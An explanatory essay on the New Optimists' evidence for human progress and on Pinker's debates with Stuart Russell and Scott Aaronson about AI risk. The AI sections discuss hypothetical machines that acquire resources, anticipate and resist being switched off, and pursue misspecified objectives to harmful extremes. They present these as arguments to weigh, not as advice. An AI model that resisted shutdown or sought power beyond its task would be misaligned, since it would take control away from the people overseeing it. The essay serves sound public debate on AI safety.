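# The New Optimists on progress and AI risk: Ridley, Rosling, Pinker and Tupy

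## Who are the New Optimists, and how good is their evidence?

The New Optimists are writers who argue from long-run statistics that human life has improved greatly, that most people don't notice this, and that it can go on improving. The label dates from the 2010s. In the Guardian article *Is the world really better than ever?*, Burkeman (2017) described them as a "loose but growing collection of pundits, academics and thinktank operatives" and wrote that their name echoes that of the New Atheists, the circle around Richard Dawkins.

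Four of them are best known. Matt Ridley is a British science writer and a former chairman of the bank Northern Rock. Hans Rosling, who died in 2017, was a Swedish physician and statistician who became famous through a 2006 TED talk. He disliked the word "optimist" and preferred "possibilist". Steven Pinker is a cognitive scientist at Harvard. Marian Tupy edits the website HumanProgress.org at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. They agree that the main trends are good, but they explain them differently and have different views of AI.

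Burkeman separated the group's central claim from others often made alongside it. The central claim, that people suffer less today than they did two centuries ago, is close to indisputable. It is more controversial to claim that the improvement will continue, or that the political and economic arrangements of recent decades produced it and so should stay. Statistics about the past bear on those claims much less directly.

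### Four books, four explanations

Ridley's *The Rational Optimist* (2010) argues that prosperity grows through trade. People who exchange goods can specialise, which gives them the practice and motive to invent better tools. Exchange also lets people combine their ideas, which Ridley compares to the way sex combines genes. People can then build on each combination, so prosperity compounds. If exchange stops, the process should reverse. Ridley's example is Tasmania, where a few thousand people lost bone tools and other techniques after rising seas cut them off from the Australian mainland. After the financial crisis of 2007–8, Ridley predicted on these grounds, in a passage that Burkeman quotes, that markets would bring about a recovery.

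Rosling was more interested in why people do not know about this progress. In his 2006 talk, he described a test in which Swedish students had to say which of two countries did better on health measures such as child mortality. They did worse than chance because they assumed that countries nearer to their own must be healthier. Russia, though nearer to Sweden, had twice Malaysia's child mortality.

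Rosling's foundation repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. Gapminder (2017) commissioned online polls that asked about 12,200 people in 14 rich countries twelve factual questions, each with three possible answers. The average score was 2.2. Random guessing would average 4, which is why Rosling liked to say that chimpanzees would beat the public. Only 10% of respondents scored above 4, compared with about 37% of random guessers, and 15% got every question wrong, compared with fewer than 1% of random guessers. According to an extract from Rosling's book *Factfulness* published by Quick and Dirty Tips, nobody got all twelve right and only one person, in Sweden, got eleven.

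People guessing at random would average 4, so respondents who scored this low must have held false beliefs. Those beliefs were mostly gloomy, since the most optimistic of the three answers was correct on most of the questions. But Gapminder chose the questions, so the finding may not hold for topics where the news is worse. It left out of the score a thirteenth question, about what climate experts forecast for temperatures, which 87% answered correctly. The survey is therefore good evidence that people in rich countries underrate progress in health, schooling and income, but weaker evidence that they are wrong about the state of the world in general.

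*Factfulness* (2018), which Rosling wrote with Ola Rosling and Anna Rosling Rönnlund, blames ten "instincts" for these errors. The gap instinct leads people to split the world into rich and poor with nothing between, although most of humanity now lives in the middle. The negativity instinct makes bad events easier to notice than slow improvements. The straight line instinct is the assumption that a rising line will keep rising; Rosling's main example was world population, which demographers expect to level off. (The same warning applies to anyone who extends a line of progress.)

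Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) is the most ambitious of the four books. It plots some 75 graphs of measures such as lifespan, wealth, safety and literacy, and credits the improvement to reason, science and humanism. Pinker argues that disorder is the natural state of things and that evolution did not shape people to be happy, so progress needs a special explanation, while poverty and disease do not. In his account, reason and science give people the knowledge to counter that disorder, humanism makes the well-being of individuals the aim rather than the glory of a nation or a god, and institutions preserve what has worked. One chapter dismisses many fears of existential threats, including AI.

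Tupy contributed a measure called the time price, which is the hours of work needed to buy a good, or its money price divided by hourly income. Suppose a good costs $10 when people earn $5 an hour, and years later costs $12 when they earn $12 an hour. The money price has risen by a fifth, but the time price has fallen from two hours to one, so an hour of work buys twice as much. Inflation cancels out because the price and the income are both in the money of the same year. In *Superabundance* (2022), Tupy and the economist Gale Pooley applied the measure to hundreds of goods and concluded that resources have grown faster than the population that consumes them, which they call superabundance.

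They also publish a yearly Simon Abundance Index, which brings in population. Human Progress' *The Simon Abundance Index 2026* (2026) shows how the calculation works. Between 1980 and 2025 the time prices of 50 basic commodities fell by 70.9% on average, so an hour of work bought 1 ÷ (1 − 0.709), or about 3.44 times as much. World population grew from 4.44 to 8.21 billion, a factor of 1.85. The index is the product of the two, with 1980 set at 100:

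100 × 3.44 × 1.85 = 636.4

All 50 commodities became more abundant over the period. The index fell during the pandemic and again after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in 2025 it was still about 9% below its 2020 peak of 700.8.

Because the index is multiplied by population, it would have risen to 185 even if an hour of work still bought exactly what it did in 1980. The gain per person is a factor of 3.44, though Human Progress at one point describes the sixfold increase as the gain per person. Human Progress also reports that each percentage point of population growth went with about 6.3 points of growth in abundance, but both totals rose over the 45 years, and their ratio cannot show that the extra people caused the extra abundance. Time prices also leave out damage that buyers do not pay for, such as carbon emissions, but a tripling of what an hour of work buys is still a large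 gain.

The index is named after Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland who held that people are "the ultimate resource", because scarcity raises prices and high prices push people to conserve, substitute and invent. In 1980 Simon made a bet with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*. Ehrlich chose $1,000 worth of five metals and expected their inflation-adjusted prices to rise by 1990. World population grew by more than 800 million in the decade, yet the prices fell by more than half, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, according to Reason's *Earth Is Nearly 520 Percent More Abundant Now Than in 1980*. Simon had some luck with the starting year, which the index also uses. Commodity prices were high in 1980 after two oil shocks, and Ehrlich might well have won a bet that started in a different year.

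### Where to draw the poverty line

The best-known attack on the group's statistics followed a January 2019 tweet in which Bill Gates shared charts from Our World in Data, the statistics site founded by the Oxford economist Max Roser. One chart showed the share of humanity in extreme poverty falling from 94% in 1820 to 10%. Jason Hickel, an anthropologist at the University of London, replied in the Guardian that this was "completely wrong". Pinker defended the chart in an email to the biologist Jerry Coyne, who posted it on the blog Why Evolution Is True in *Is the world really getting poorer?* (2019). Hickel then answered point by point in *A letter to Steven Pinker (and Bill Gates, for that matter)*.

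The poverty line at the time was $1.90 a day, meaning what $1.90 would have bought in the United States in 2011. Hickel thinks this is absurdly low. He asks how only about 700 million people could be poor by that line when the UN's food agency counted 815 million without enough calories for even minimal activity. He prefers a line of about $7.40 a day, one researcher's estimate of what a person needs to reach a normal life expectancy.

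Pinker answered that the choice of cutoff is "irrelevant" because the entire distribution of incomes has shifted upwards, so the trend is the same wherever the line falls. He is right about the direction of the trend, but its size does depend on the line. At $7.40, by Hickel's figures, the share of people in poverty fell only modestly, from 71% in 1981 to 58% in 2013, and the number of poor people rose from 3.2 to 4.2 billion. Hickel holds that the absolute number is what matters, and points out that governments originally set their target in absolute numbers, in the Rome Declaration of 1996, before moving to proportions.

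Both descriptions fit the same data. Hickel's figures imply that the number of people living above $7.40 a day rose from about 1.3 billion to about 3 billion, while the number below it grew by one billion. Whether that counts as success depends partly on the comparison. Pinker and Roser compare the present with the past, while Hickel compares it with what a world this rich could do, and says that the capacity to end poverty has grown much faster than poverty has shrunk. Burkeman similarly complained that improvement since 1800 is beside the point if things are nowhere near as good as they ought to be. This disagreement is about what people owe one another, so choosing a poverty line can't settle it.

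Hickel's criticism of the early part of the chart is stronger. Household surveys on poverty go back only to 1981. For 1820 to 1970 the chart relies on estimates of GDP per head, which cover few countries in the global South and, Hickel argues, miss what people got from common land, forests and rivers. Colonial powers took much of that away, so a family could gain a wage and still become worse off. Roser and a colleague, Joe Hasell, replied that economic historians do try to count income from outside the market. Hickel, in *A response to Noah Smith about global poverty*, denies that the data behind this chart include it. *Capitalism and extreme poverty* (Sullivan and Hickel, 2022) later shifted the historical argument to real wages, human height and mortality.

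The World Bank's own researchers are cautious about the distant past. In *Extreme Poverty*, Mahler (2026) extends the series back to 1950, when about 60% of humanity was extremely poor, but says this takes "strong assumptions" and leaves significant uncertainty. Claims about 1820 must be even less certain. Pinker's better reply is that other measures also improved. Child mortality is the most persuasive of these, because counting deaths doesn't require putting a price on resources such as forests. Hickel accepts those gains and calls them "fantastic news", but denies that they show anything about poverty itself.

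### What caused the improvement?

In the email to Coyne, Pinker attributed the fall in poverty to "markets and globalization". Hickel replies that most of it happened in East Asia, where governments protected and directed their industries and liberalised "partially, gradually, and on their own terms". By Hickel's count, the share of people outside China living in poverty rose from 62% to 68% between 1980 and 2000, when the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank pressed standard free-market reforms on poor countries. In the email, Pinker also cited successes outside China, including Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Rwanda and Vietnam.

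The fall in extreme poverty was concentrated in Asia. According to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*, published in October 2026, China went from a billion people in extreme poverty in 1990 to almost none by 2015, and without China and India the world's progress looks "much more modest". Mahler adds that China cannot account for all of the progress, since South Korea and other countries also escaped extreme poverty, and says bursts of rapid economic growth were a major cause.

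It seems well established that growth cut poverty, but much less clear which policies produced the growth. China, the most important case, supports both free-marketeers and their critics because it opened its markets while keeping strong state control over its economy, and we can't observe what would have happened if it had done only one of these. Among the 43 countries that Mahler finds off course to reduce extreme poverty to 10% by 2050, all but ten suffer from armed conflict, poor economic management or high levels of corruption. Peace and competent government therefore matter a good deal, which neither side would dispute.

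The case for Enlightenment values is harder to test. Pinker's graphs show trends over time, and a decline after 1800 isn't enough to separate the effect of humanism from that of coal, vaccines or trade. China's escape from poverty took place under one-party rule, which fits "science" better than "humanism". Pinker's detailed account of falling poverty is more concrete than his book's subtitle. He follows the development economist Steven Radelet in listing the decline of communism, better leaders, the end of the Cold War, globalisation, and science and technology. Pinker and Hickel disagree less about health than their tone suggests. Hickel credits sanitation, antibiotics and vaccines, which are all products of applied science, and adds that public systems delivered them.

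### Where the trends stand in 2025 and 2026

The long-run gains remain, but progress has slowed badly since Pinker and Rosling published. In June 2025 the World Bank raised its extreme poverty line from $2.15 to $3 a day. The change added 125 million people to the count without anyone becoming poorer, as Our World in Data explains in IntelliNews' *Extreme poverty falling steadily*. By the new line, the number of people in extreme poverty fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Poverty* page.

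Nearly all of that fall happened more than a few years ago. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) describes progress as being at "a standstill". One person in ten is extremely poor, the same rate as in 2019, and 243 million fewer people would be poor today if the pace of 2000–13 had continued. Progress has stalled largely because the Asian countries that drove the decline have few extremely poor people left. Poverty is now concentrated in Sub-Saharan Africa and in places at war, where economies grow slowly and populations grow quickly. If growth continues at the past decade's rates, the World Bank expects both the rate and the number of people in extreme poverty to be higher in 2030. The United Nations' *No poverty* page gives a slightly more hopeful figure for 2030, about 9%. Mahler projects that if countries stay on their present paths, the rate will be about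 15% in 2050, or 600 million more people than today.

Our World in Data's *A history of global living conditions* suggests that newspapers could have run the headline "The number of people in extreme poverty fell by 130,000 since yesterday" every day since 1990. That would not have been true on an average day since 2019, because the poverty rate has been flat while the population has grown. Human Progress' *Global extreme poverty rate fell from 2022 to 2025* carries a more favorable World Bank summary, in which the rate falls from 10.5% to 9.9%. Starting in 2022, just after the worst of the pandemic, makes the trend look better.

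Although progress against extreme poverty has stalled, poverty at $4.20 and $8.30 a day has kept falling at its earlier pace, as Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026) reports from the same World Bank study. A higher poverty line, which Hickel wanted because it made progress look weaker, has therefore made progress look stronger over the past decade. Growth has missed the very poorest, whose average consumption has risen by only 10% since 1990, to $1.95 a day, against about 70% for the world as a whole, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*. That comparison somewhat overstates the neglect, because anyone who rises above $3 leaves the group, so its average can never pass $3. This does not as easily explain why the average has fallen over the past decade.

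Child mortality shows a similar pattern. More than two in five newborns died before the age of five in 1800, nearly one in four in 1950, one in 11 in 1990 and one in 27 in 2024, according to figures compiled in *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled* (Parrou and Kraus, 2026). Deaths have more than halved since 2000, to 4.9 million in 2024, but the pace of decline has slowed by more than 60% since 2015, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). The Gates Foundation's *Three takeaways from the 2025 Goalkeepers Report* (2025) projected that deaths would rise to 4.8 million in 2025, the first increase in a generation. That number is lower than the UN's 4.9 million for 2024 because the foundation uses a different data series.

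Democracy has done worst of the three. Burkeman reports that in 2017 the New Optimists could point to about 120 democracies among 193 countries, up from 40 in 1972. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which uses stricter criteria, found 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024. Autocracies were in the majority for the first time in over twenty years.

All of these setbacks leave survivors who can recover. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A superintelligence is a machine that makes better decisions than humans in nearly all fields. Some researchers regard it as a source of existential risk, but Pinker disputes that the idea of superintelligence is coherent.

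## Why does Pinker doubt that AI could end humanity, and how did Stuart Russell answer?

Pinker's most persistent opponent on AI is Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on the subject. Both commented in 2014 on *The Myth Of AI*, a conversation on Edge.org, a website where scientists write for general readers. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, warned that a machine can do exactly what people ask and still produce a result they hate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, complained in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that some participants had probably not had time to read *Superintelligence*, the book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom behind the argument. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, called fears of runaway computers "a waste of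 emotional energy" and likened them to the Y2K bug, the date fault that many people expected to cause chaos in 2000.

Pinker made the case at greater length in the "Existential Threats" chapter of *Enlightenment Now*, and he adapted the part on AI for Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*. Russell (2019) answered him by name in *Human Compatible*. In June 2020 the two debated on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Russell is more convincing about what could go wrong in principle, but Pinker's doubts about particular disaster stories hold up better.

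### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Pinker thinks intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, each with its own knowledge, so it makes no sense to ask when a machine will pass the human level. He thinks people who talk about superintelligence treat intelligence as a single substance, of which animals have a little, humans have more and a machine could have more still. In 2020 he said that nobody can compare a squirrel or an octopus with a person and then "imagine even more of that". He also argues that knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world, which takes time however fast the processor runs. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who similarly argues that a machine that designed a better chip would still have to get it manufactured.

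Russell accepts that there is no single scale of intelligence but says his argument doesn't need one. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. This advantage doesn't protect chimpanzees, who survive only because humans allow it.

In the debate, Russell described how researchers might get from games to the real world. Programs already beat the best humans at Go, but a Go player sees the whole board, knows all the rules, and has a couple of hundred legal moves in a game that lasts a couple of hundred turns. In life, much is hidden and people learn the rules as they go. A person has about 600 muscles and could move each perhaps ten times a second, which makes 6,000 possible actions a second, or nearly two trillion over ten years. AI researchers try to relax the restrictions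 found in games without making the programs' decisions worse. A program that needed none of these restrictions could plan better than a general or a chief executive. Russell was "reasonably confident" that this would happen by the end of the century, which was later than most AI researchers expected.

This answers Pinker's objection. A superintelligence would need many abilities, but nobody has to measure them on one scale. Pinker's argument is stronger against the idea that a machine could make itself almost omniscient overnight, and Russell conceded that some claims about perfect prediction are "complete nonsense".

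Russell also warns against betting that scientists will fail. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report in the next morning's *Times*, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Pinker had already replied in 2015 that experts have also overestimated progress, promising nuclear-powered cars and underwater cities.

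### Would an intelligent machine seek power?

Pinker argues that people who fear a robot takeover confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Humans have both, he says, because natural selection favored those who won contests for mates and resources. Engineers do not need to build that wish into a machine, and Pinker accuses the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto it.

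Russell agrees that intelligence and goals are separate. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any final goal. Becoming a better driver will not make a self-driving car refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. But Russell thinks a machine with no love of power would still have reason to acquire it, because more computing power or money helps with almost any task, and a robot can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces a 2014 comment in which he wrote that a capable system will seek resources "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task".

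Russell expects a machine to protect itself only as far as this helps with its task. Pinker points out that an iPhone does nothing to stop its owner dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings in defence of the colony. These examples refute the claim that every complex system must protect itself at all costs. But a phone makes no plans, and the bee's death serves the colony, which fits Russell's account. Pinker's better objection is to ask why a smarter machine should compete with people at all, and the answer depends on what the machine's goal leaves out.

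### Would anyone build a machine with the wrong goal?

In other disaster stories, the machine does what someone told it to do, with terrible results. It floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level, or turns everything within reach into paper clips, including people. Pinker calls these stories "self-refuting". He argues that they require designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but can't work out what its owners meant. For Pinker, intelligence includes understanding what a speaker intends and balancing several goals. Even a car is designed to balance goals, with brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine.

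Russell replies that the problem is what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people fix an objective in advance and the machine optimises it. Adding goals does not help, because the machine has to trade them off, which makes them equivalent to a single ranking of possible futures. If the objective has a thousand terms, he says, there are probably a million more that nobody thought of. His example is the colour of the sky, which appears on no list of human values because nobody is proposing to change it. Plenty of people would still be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

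A machine can reduce people's welfare to zero if its designers leave out one thing people value. Suppose it has 10 units of a resource to divide between two goods, x and y. People's welfare is x × y, but the designers told the machine to maximize only x. At the start, x is 2 and y is 8, so welfare is 16. As the machine moves units from y to x, welfare rises to 25, when both goods are at 5. The machine keeps moving units because its objective counts only x. Welfare is back at 16 when x is 8 and y is 2, and it falls to zero at the machine's optimum, where x is 10 and y is 0.

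Suppose the designers add another good, z, to the objective. The machine divides the 10 units between x and z and still leaves nothing for y, because any unit given to y could raise x or z instead. The same happens however many other goods the designers add, as long as they leave out y.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), working at the Berkeley centre that Russell founded, proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They assume that goods compete for limited resources and that the machine's score rises whenever a good listed in its objective increases. If the machine settles on a final state, every unlisted good ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could still raise its score by slightly reducing an unlisted good and using the freed resources to increase a listed one.

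That theorem alone does not imply a catastrophe, because the final state may still be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a company that ranks online content and cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Its total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement, and nothing can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 of each and a tolerable total of 14.1. Unlimited losses also require, roughly, that no gains in other goods can make up for an endless decline in one, and that an unlisted good can fall far enough.

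The argument also assumes a machine that maximises something. It may not hold if the listed variables only have to reach ordinary values, according to *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum. A machine with the goal x = 4 could leave six units for y, though it might still use them to make sure that x is 4.

Pinker also argues that a clever machine would understand what people meant. Russell answers that understanding is not enough. A machine may know that people like the sky blue, but nothing in the standard model makes it care about a preference that its objective omits. Pinker cannot easily deny this, because his argument about domination also separates intelligence from goals. He holds that being smart does not make a machine want power, and the same reasoning implies that it does not make a machine want what its owners meant.

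Pinker can still say that competent designers would never release such a machine. Russell's evidence against this is an exchange with Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer then at Facebook. LeCun had told him that only someone extremely stupid would deploy a powerful system worldwide with an incorrect objective. Russell asked about optimising for clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had given that up years ago, and when Russell asked why, LeCun said it was the incorrect objective. Competent engineers had therefore made this mistake on a global scale. They had also noticed and corrected it, as Pinker would expect, but their system could not resist being corrected.

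### Is ordinary testing enough?

Pinker can cite a strong safety record to support his claim that engineers would catch such errors. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he writes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers studied accident statistics and changed rules and designs in response. He expects them to develop AI in the same way, building it in steps and testing it before they use it.

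Russell doubts that anyone could adequately test a machine more capable than its testers. Intel ran billions of test calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed a bug that made some results wrong. (Russell called it a multiplication bug, but the 1994 Pentium flaw was in division.) Mathematical verification of the circuit would have exposed it. AI is much harder to check, because testers would need to know how the machine's actions would change the world, and nobody can simulate the whole world. Russell doesn't trust the off switch either, because a superintelligent machine would have foreseen its use. He thinks people could no more "just switch it off" than beat the Go program AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares.

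Pinker replied that if the world is too complicated for engineers to predict what a machine will do, it is also too complicated for the machine to predict what people will do, so the flawless takeovers in disaster stories won't happen. This is a good reply to those stories, but it works less well against Russell, because a machine could do great harm without perfect foresight.

Russell's example was the fossil fuel industry, which the inventor Danny Hillis compares to an AI system with a badly designed objective. Pinker preferred the simpler explanation that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage fossil fuels do. But damage that nobody pays for is what Russell means by something missing from the objective, so the two explanations are closer than Pinker implied.

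Pinker and Russell also disagree about what a culture of safety is. Pinker thinks that advanced societies already have one and that people alarmed about AI ignore it. Russell says a culture of safety means people pointing out how things could fail. He compares Pinker to someone who sees a road accident and says there is no need to call an ambulance because somebody else will. The fall in accident deaths gives each of them some support. It shows that societies can make dangerous technology far safer, but they learned how from many accidents, and nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone.

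### What does worrying cost?

Pinker thinks fear of technology is itself harmful. He says the accident at Three Mile Island killed no one, yet fear of nuclear power kept other countries from adopting it as widely as France did, which made climate change worse. Fear of AI could likewise deprive people of its benefits, and he thinks it draws clever people away from work on climate change, pandemics and preventing nuclear war.

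Pinker also thinks talk of doom encourages fatalism. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in a passage reproduced in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* by Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk who now publishes as Émile P. Torres. Among people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the grim outlook meant focusing on themselves and their loved ones. This is weak evidence that warnings cause selfishness, since a gloomy temperament could produce both answers.

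Pinker particularly dislikes arguments that multiply a tiny probability of extinction by a nearly infinite loss. By that reasoning, he said, people should also guard against the evolution of "toxic killer gerbils", since the probability is not exactly zero. He is right that such reasoning could justify spending any amount on anything, but Russell does not rely on it. Russell replied that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding killer gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether that was a good idea. He is worried because companies are trying to build very powerful machines and may succeed.

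Pinker and Russell draw opposite lessons from the history of nuclear power. Pinker blames public fear for the slowdown in building plants, while Russell blames the accidents that caused the fear. Russell notes that since 1990 the world has commissioned new plants at about a tenth of the rate before Chernobyl. Both can be right, because the public may have overreacted and a safer industry would still have caused less fear.

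### Where they agreed, and what Russell proposed

Pinker and Russell both expected enormous benefits from AI, and neither expected it to wipe out humanity. Russell said in 2020 that he did not find destruction by superintelligent AI "particularly plausible". He thought people would probably get early warnings, and would then either restrict further development or work out how to make it safe. Pinker granted that a super-optimiser with a single goal would be a menace, and that he had perhaps overestimated the AI community's common sense.

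Pinker and Russell don't fully agree, because Russell's forecast assumed that people would heed the warnings. If everyone took Pinker's advice and stopped worrying, Russell would have one less reason for optimism. By March 2023, Russell was asking for restrictions himself. Skeptic lists him as a signatory of an open letter that called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

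Russell would give up the fixed objective. In *Human Compatible* he proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what these are, and that it should learn about them from human behaviour. In the example with x and y, a machine unsure whether people valued y would have a reason to ask before using it up. It would also have a reason to let people switch it off, since they would presumably do so only if it was doing something they disliked. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found some theoretical support for this approach. In their model, people do benefit from the machine if they can keep revising its objective as the situation changes.

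A machine of this kind would do much of what Pinker counts as intelligence, because it would try to work out what its owners intended. Russell argued that engineers have to build this in and did not yet know how. One difficulty is that human preferences can change, so it might be easier for a machine to alter what people want than to provide it. Russell offered no full solution to this problem and said he was "not that optimistic" that it was an easy one.

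### Did Pinker misuse his sources?

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker had earlier included Russell in a list of AI experts who dismiss the threat. Torres objected to this as part of a wider attack on the chapter, which *A Detailed Critique* accuses of misrepresenting ideas, cherry-picking data and misquoting sources. Torres repeated the attack in Salon in January 2019, and Pinker replied in an email that Jerry Coyne posted on Why Evolution Is True. Pinker pointed out that Russell, in the disputed article, had also written that "there are reasons for optimism" and listed five ways people would manage the risks. Pinker took these as reasons to think the fears were misconceived in the first place.

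Torres was right about Russell, whose list of ways to manage the danger implies that he believes it exists. Russell had also been saying so publicly since April 2014, when he wrote an article about it with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists. Pinker's chapter quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because they just call it building bridges. Pinker takes this to mean that AI engineers will make their machines safe as a matter of course. The remark fits Russell's other statements better if it describes what AI engineering ought to become.

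Pinker has a better defence of some other quotations. He had quoted the writer Eric Zencey on the seductions of apocalyptic thinking, and Zencey told him that being seductive "doesn't make it wrong". Pinker answered that he had borrowed an apt phrase and never claimed that Zencey shared his conclusion. That is fair, but it does not excuse the list, which credited Russell with a position he did not hold. Pinker's arguments don't depend on Russell, though his appeal to expert opinion is weaker without him.

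## How has Pinker's case fared as AI has advanced?

When Pinker and Russell debated in 2020, they argued mostly about machines that nobody had built. Two years later Pinker was arguing about OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model, which is a program that learns to continue a text from statistical patterns in an enormous amount of writing. Its successors have become much more capable than Pinker expected. Their progress is strong evidence against his view of what machines will be able to do, but much weaker evidence about what they will try to do.

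### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

In June 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, an exchange that grew out of emails about GPT-3's mistakes. Two critics, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, had collected simple questions that GPT-3 got wrong. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected larger versions to get them right.

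Pinker thought it made little sense to ask whether larger models would lead to "general intelligence", because he thinks the term is meaningless. He defined intelligence as something like "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment", so a basketball tactic can be intelligent for a team that wants to win and stupid for one that wants to lose. By this definition, there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and Pinker expected engineers to produce "just better and better gadgets".

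Aaronson could not define superintelligence either, but thought he could describe one: a computer that simulates Einstein's brain, neuron by neuron, a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If thousands of copies worked together, along with simulations of other great minds, ordinary people would have little intellectual work left except to understand the results and carry them out. If the brain works by computation, nothing in principle rules this out, and whether anyone can build such a computer is an engineering question.

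Pinker replied that speed is not intelligence. Einstein did less well in quantum physics, and he believed that only a world government could save humanity, a view he would simply have expressed sooner if he had thought faster. Pinker added that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of theories to search, a thousandfold speed-up covers only about ten more choices, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Davis made a similar point in a comment that appears in New Savanna's *Just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022). A mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity and atomic theory would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers if he were sped up a thousandfold.

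Pinker is right that speed can't replace talent, but Aaronson's simulated Einstein already has the real one's gift for finding the few theories worth considering. Pinker's better reply is that science needs particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials, which take time, so "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold". Aaronson had allowed for some of this, since his Einstein would propose experiments and wait for people to do them. On either account, such a machine would advance mathematics much faster than medicine.

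Aaronson and Pinker returned to the subject that July in Aaronson's post *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* The writer Sarah Constantin had pointed out that Pinker defends the use of *g*, the statistical factor behind people's tendency to perform similarly across all kinds of mental tests. This raised the question of why one couldn't imagine a machine with far more *g* than any human. Pinker answered that *g* measures differences among humans and is like a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines may also have better sound systems, but that doesn't explain how engines work or make a "supervehicle" possible. He compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone would recognise but no single thing in the world could produce.

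Aaronson replied that if people would recognise superintelligence, the idea is coherent, and the only question left is whether it is physically possible. He saw little reason to think the human brain is near the limit. The width of the birth canal and the body's energy supply restricted its size, and it did not evolve to do algebraic number theory. Aaronson's argument is stronger. As he pointed out, a sceptic in the nineteenth century could have mocked the idea of one device that plays music, does difficult sums and orders food. Pinker fairly answered that imagination misleads in both directions, since people once predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that never arrived.

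### What Pinker expected of language models

Pinker's forecasts are easier to check than his arguments. In his first exchange with Aaronson, he considered whether each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before. He wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it," and argued that more training could at best make up for the lack of a model of the world.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (February 2023), Pinker described asking ChatGPT whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was alive at noon. It replied that it had no information about noon. He thought the systems would make fewer such mistakes but would never stop making them. He also expected people would "probably always" have devices that beat them at some tasks and not at others. When the interviewer asked about exponential progress, he said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially,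 but it will improve."

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes only the first half of that sentence. He accuses Pinker of thinking at every stage since 2019 that AI was unlikely to get any more intelligent. This is unfair, because Pinker had predicted better and better gadgets, but he did underestimate how much better they would get, and how soon. Alexander points out that GPT-4 could do the simple sums that GPT-3 could not, and that an internal OpenAI model has since solved Navier–Stokes.

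The Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If every agent ran throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century's worth. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November 2026, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that infinite speeds can arise without an outside force, as Terence Tao reported that month. Aaronson had said in 2022 that the rest of the decade would show whether language models could produce original proofs, and they did so four years later.

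Pinker can defend some of what he said. Since GPT-3, developers have made systems larger, but they have also trained them to reason through problems and given them tools, so size alone may not have been enough. Whether progress has been exponential depends on the measure, and Pinker himself argues that there is no single measure of intelligence. Mathematics needs no laboratory, so even a great proof by an AI is little evidence against his claim that experiments limit the speed of science. He may still be right that people do not think as language models do, since children talk fairly well after three years, while GPT-3 needed training text equivalent to about 10,000 years of continuous speech.

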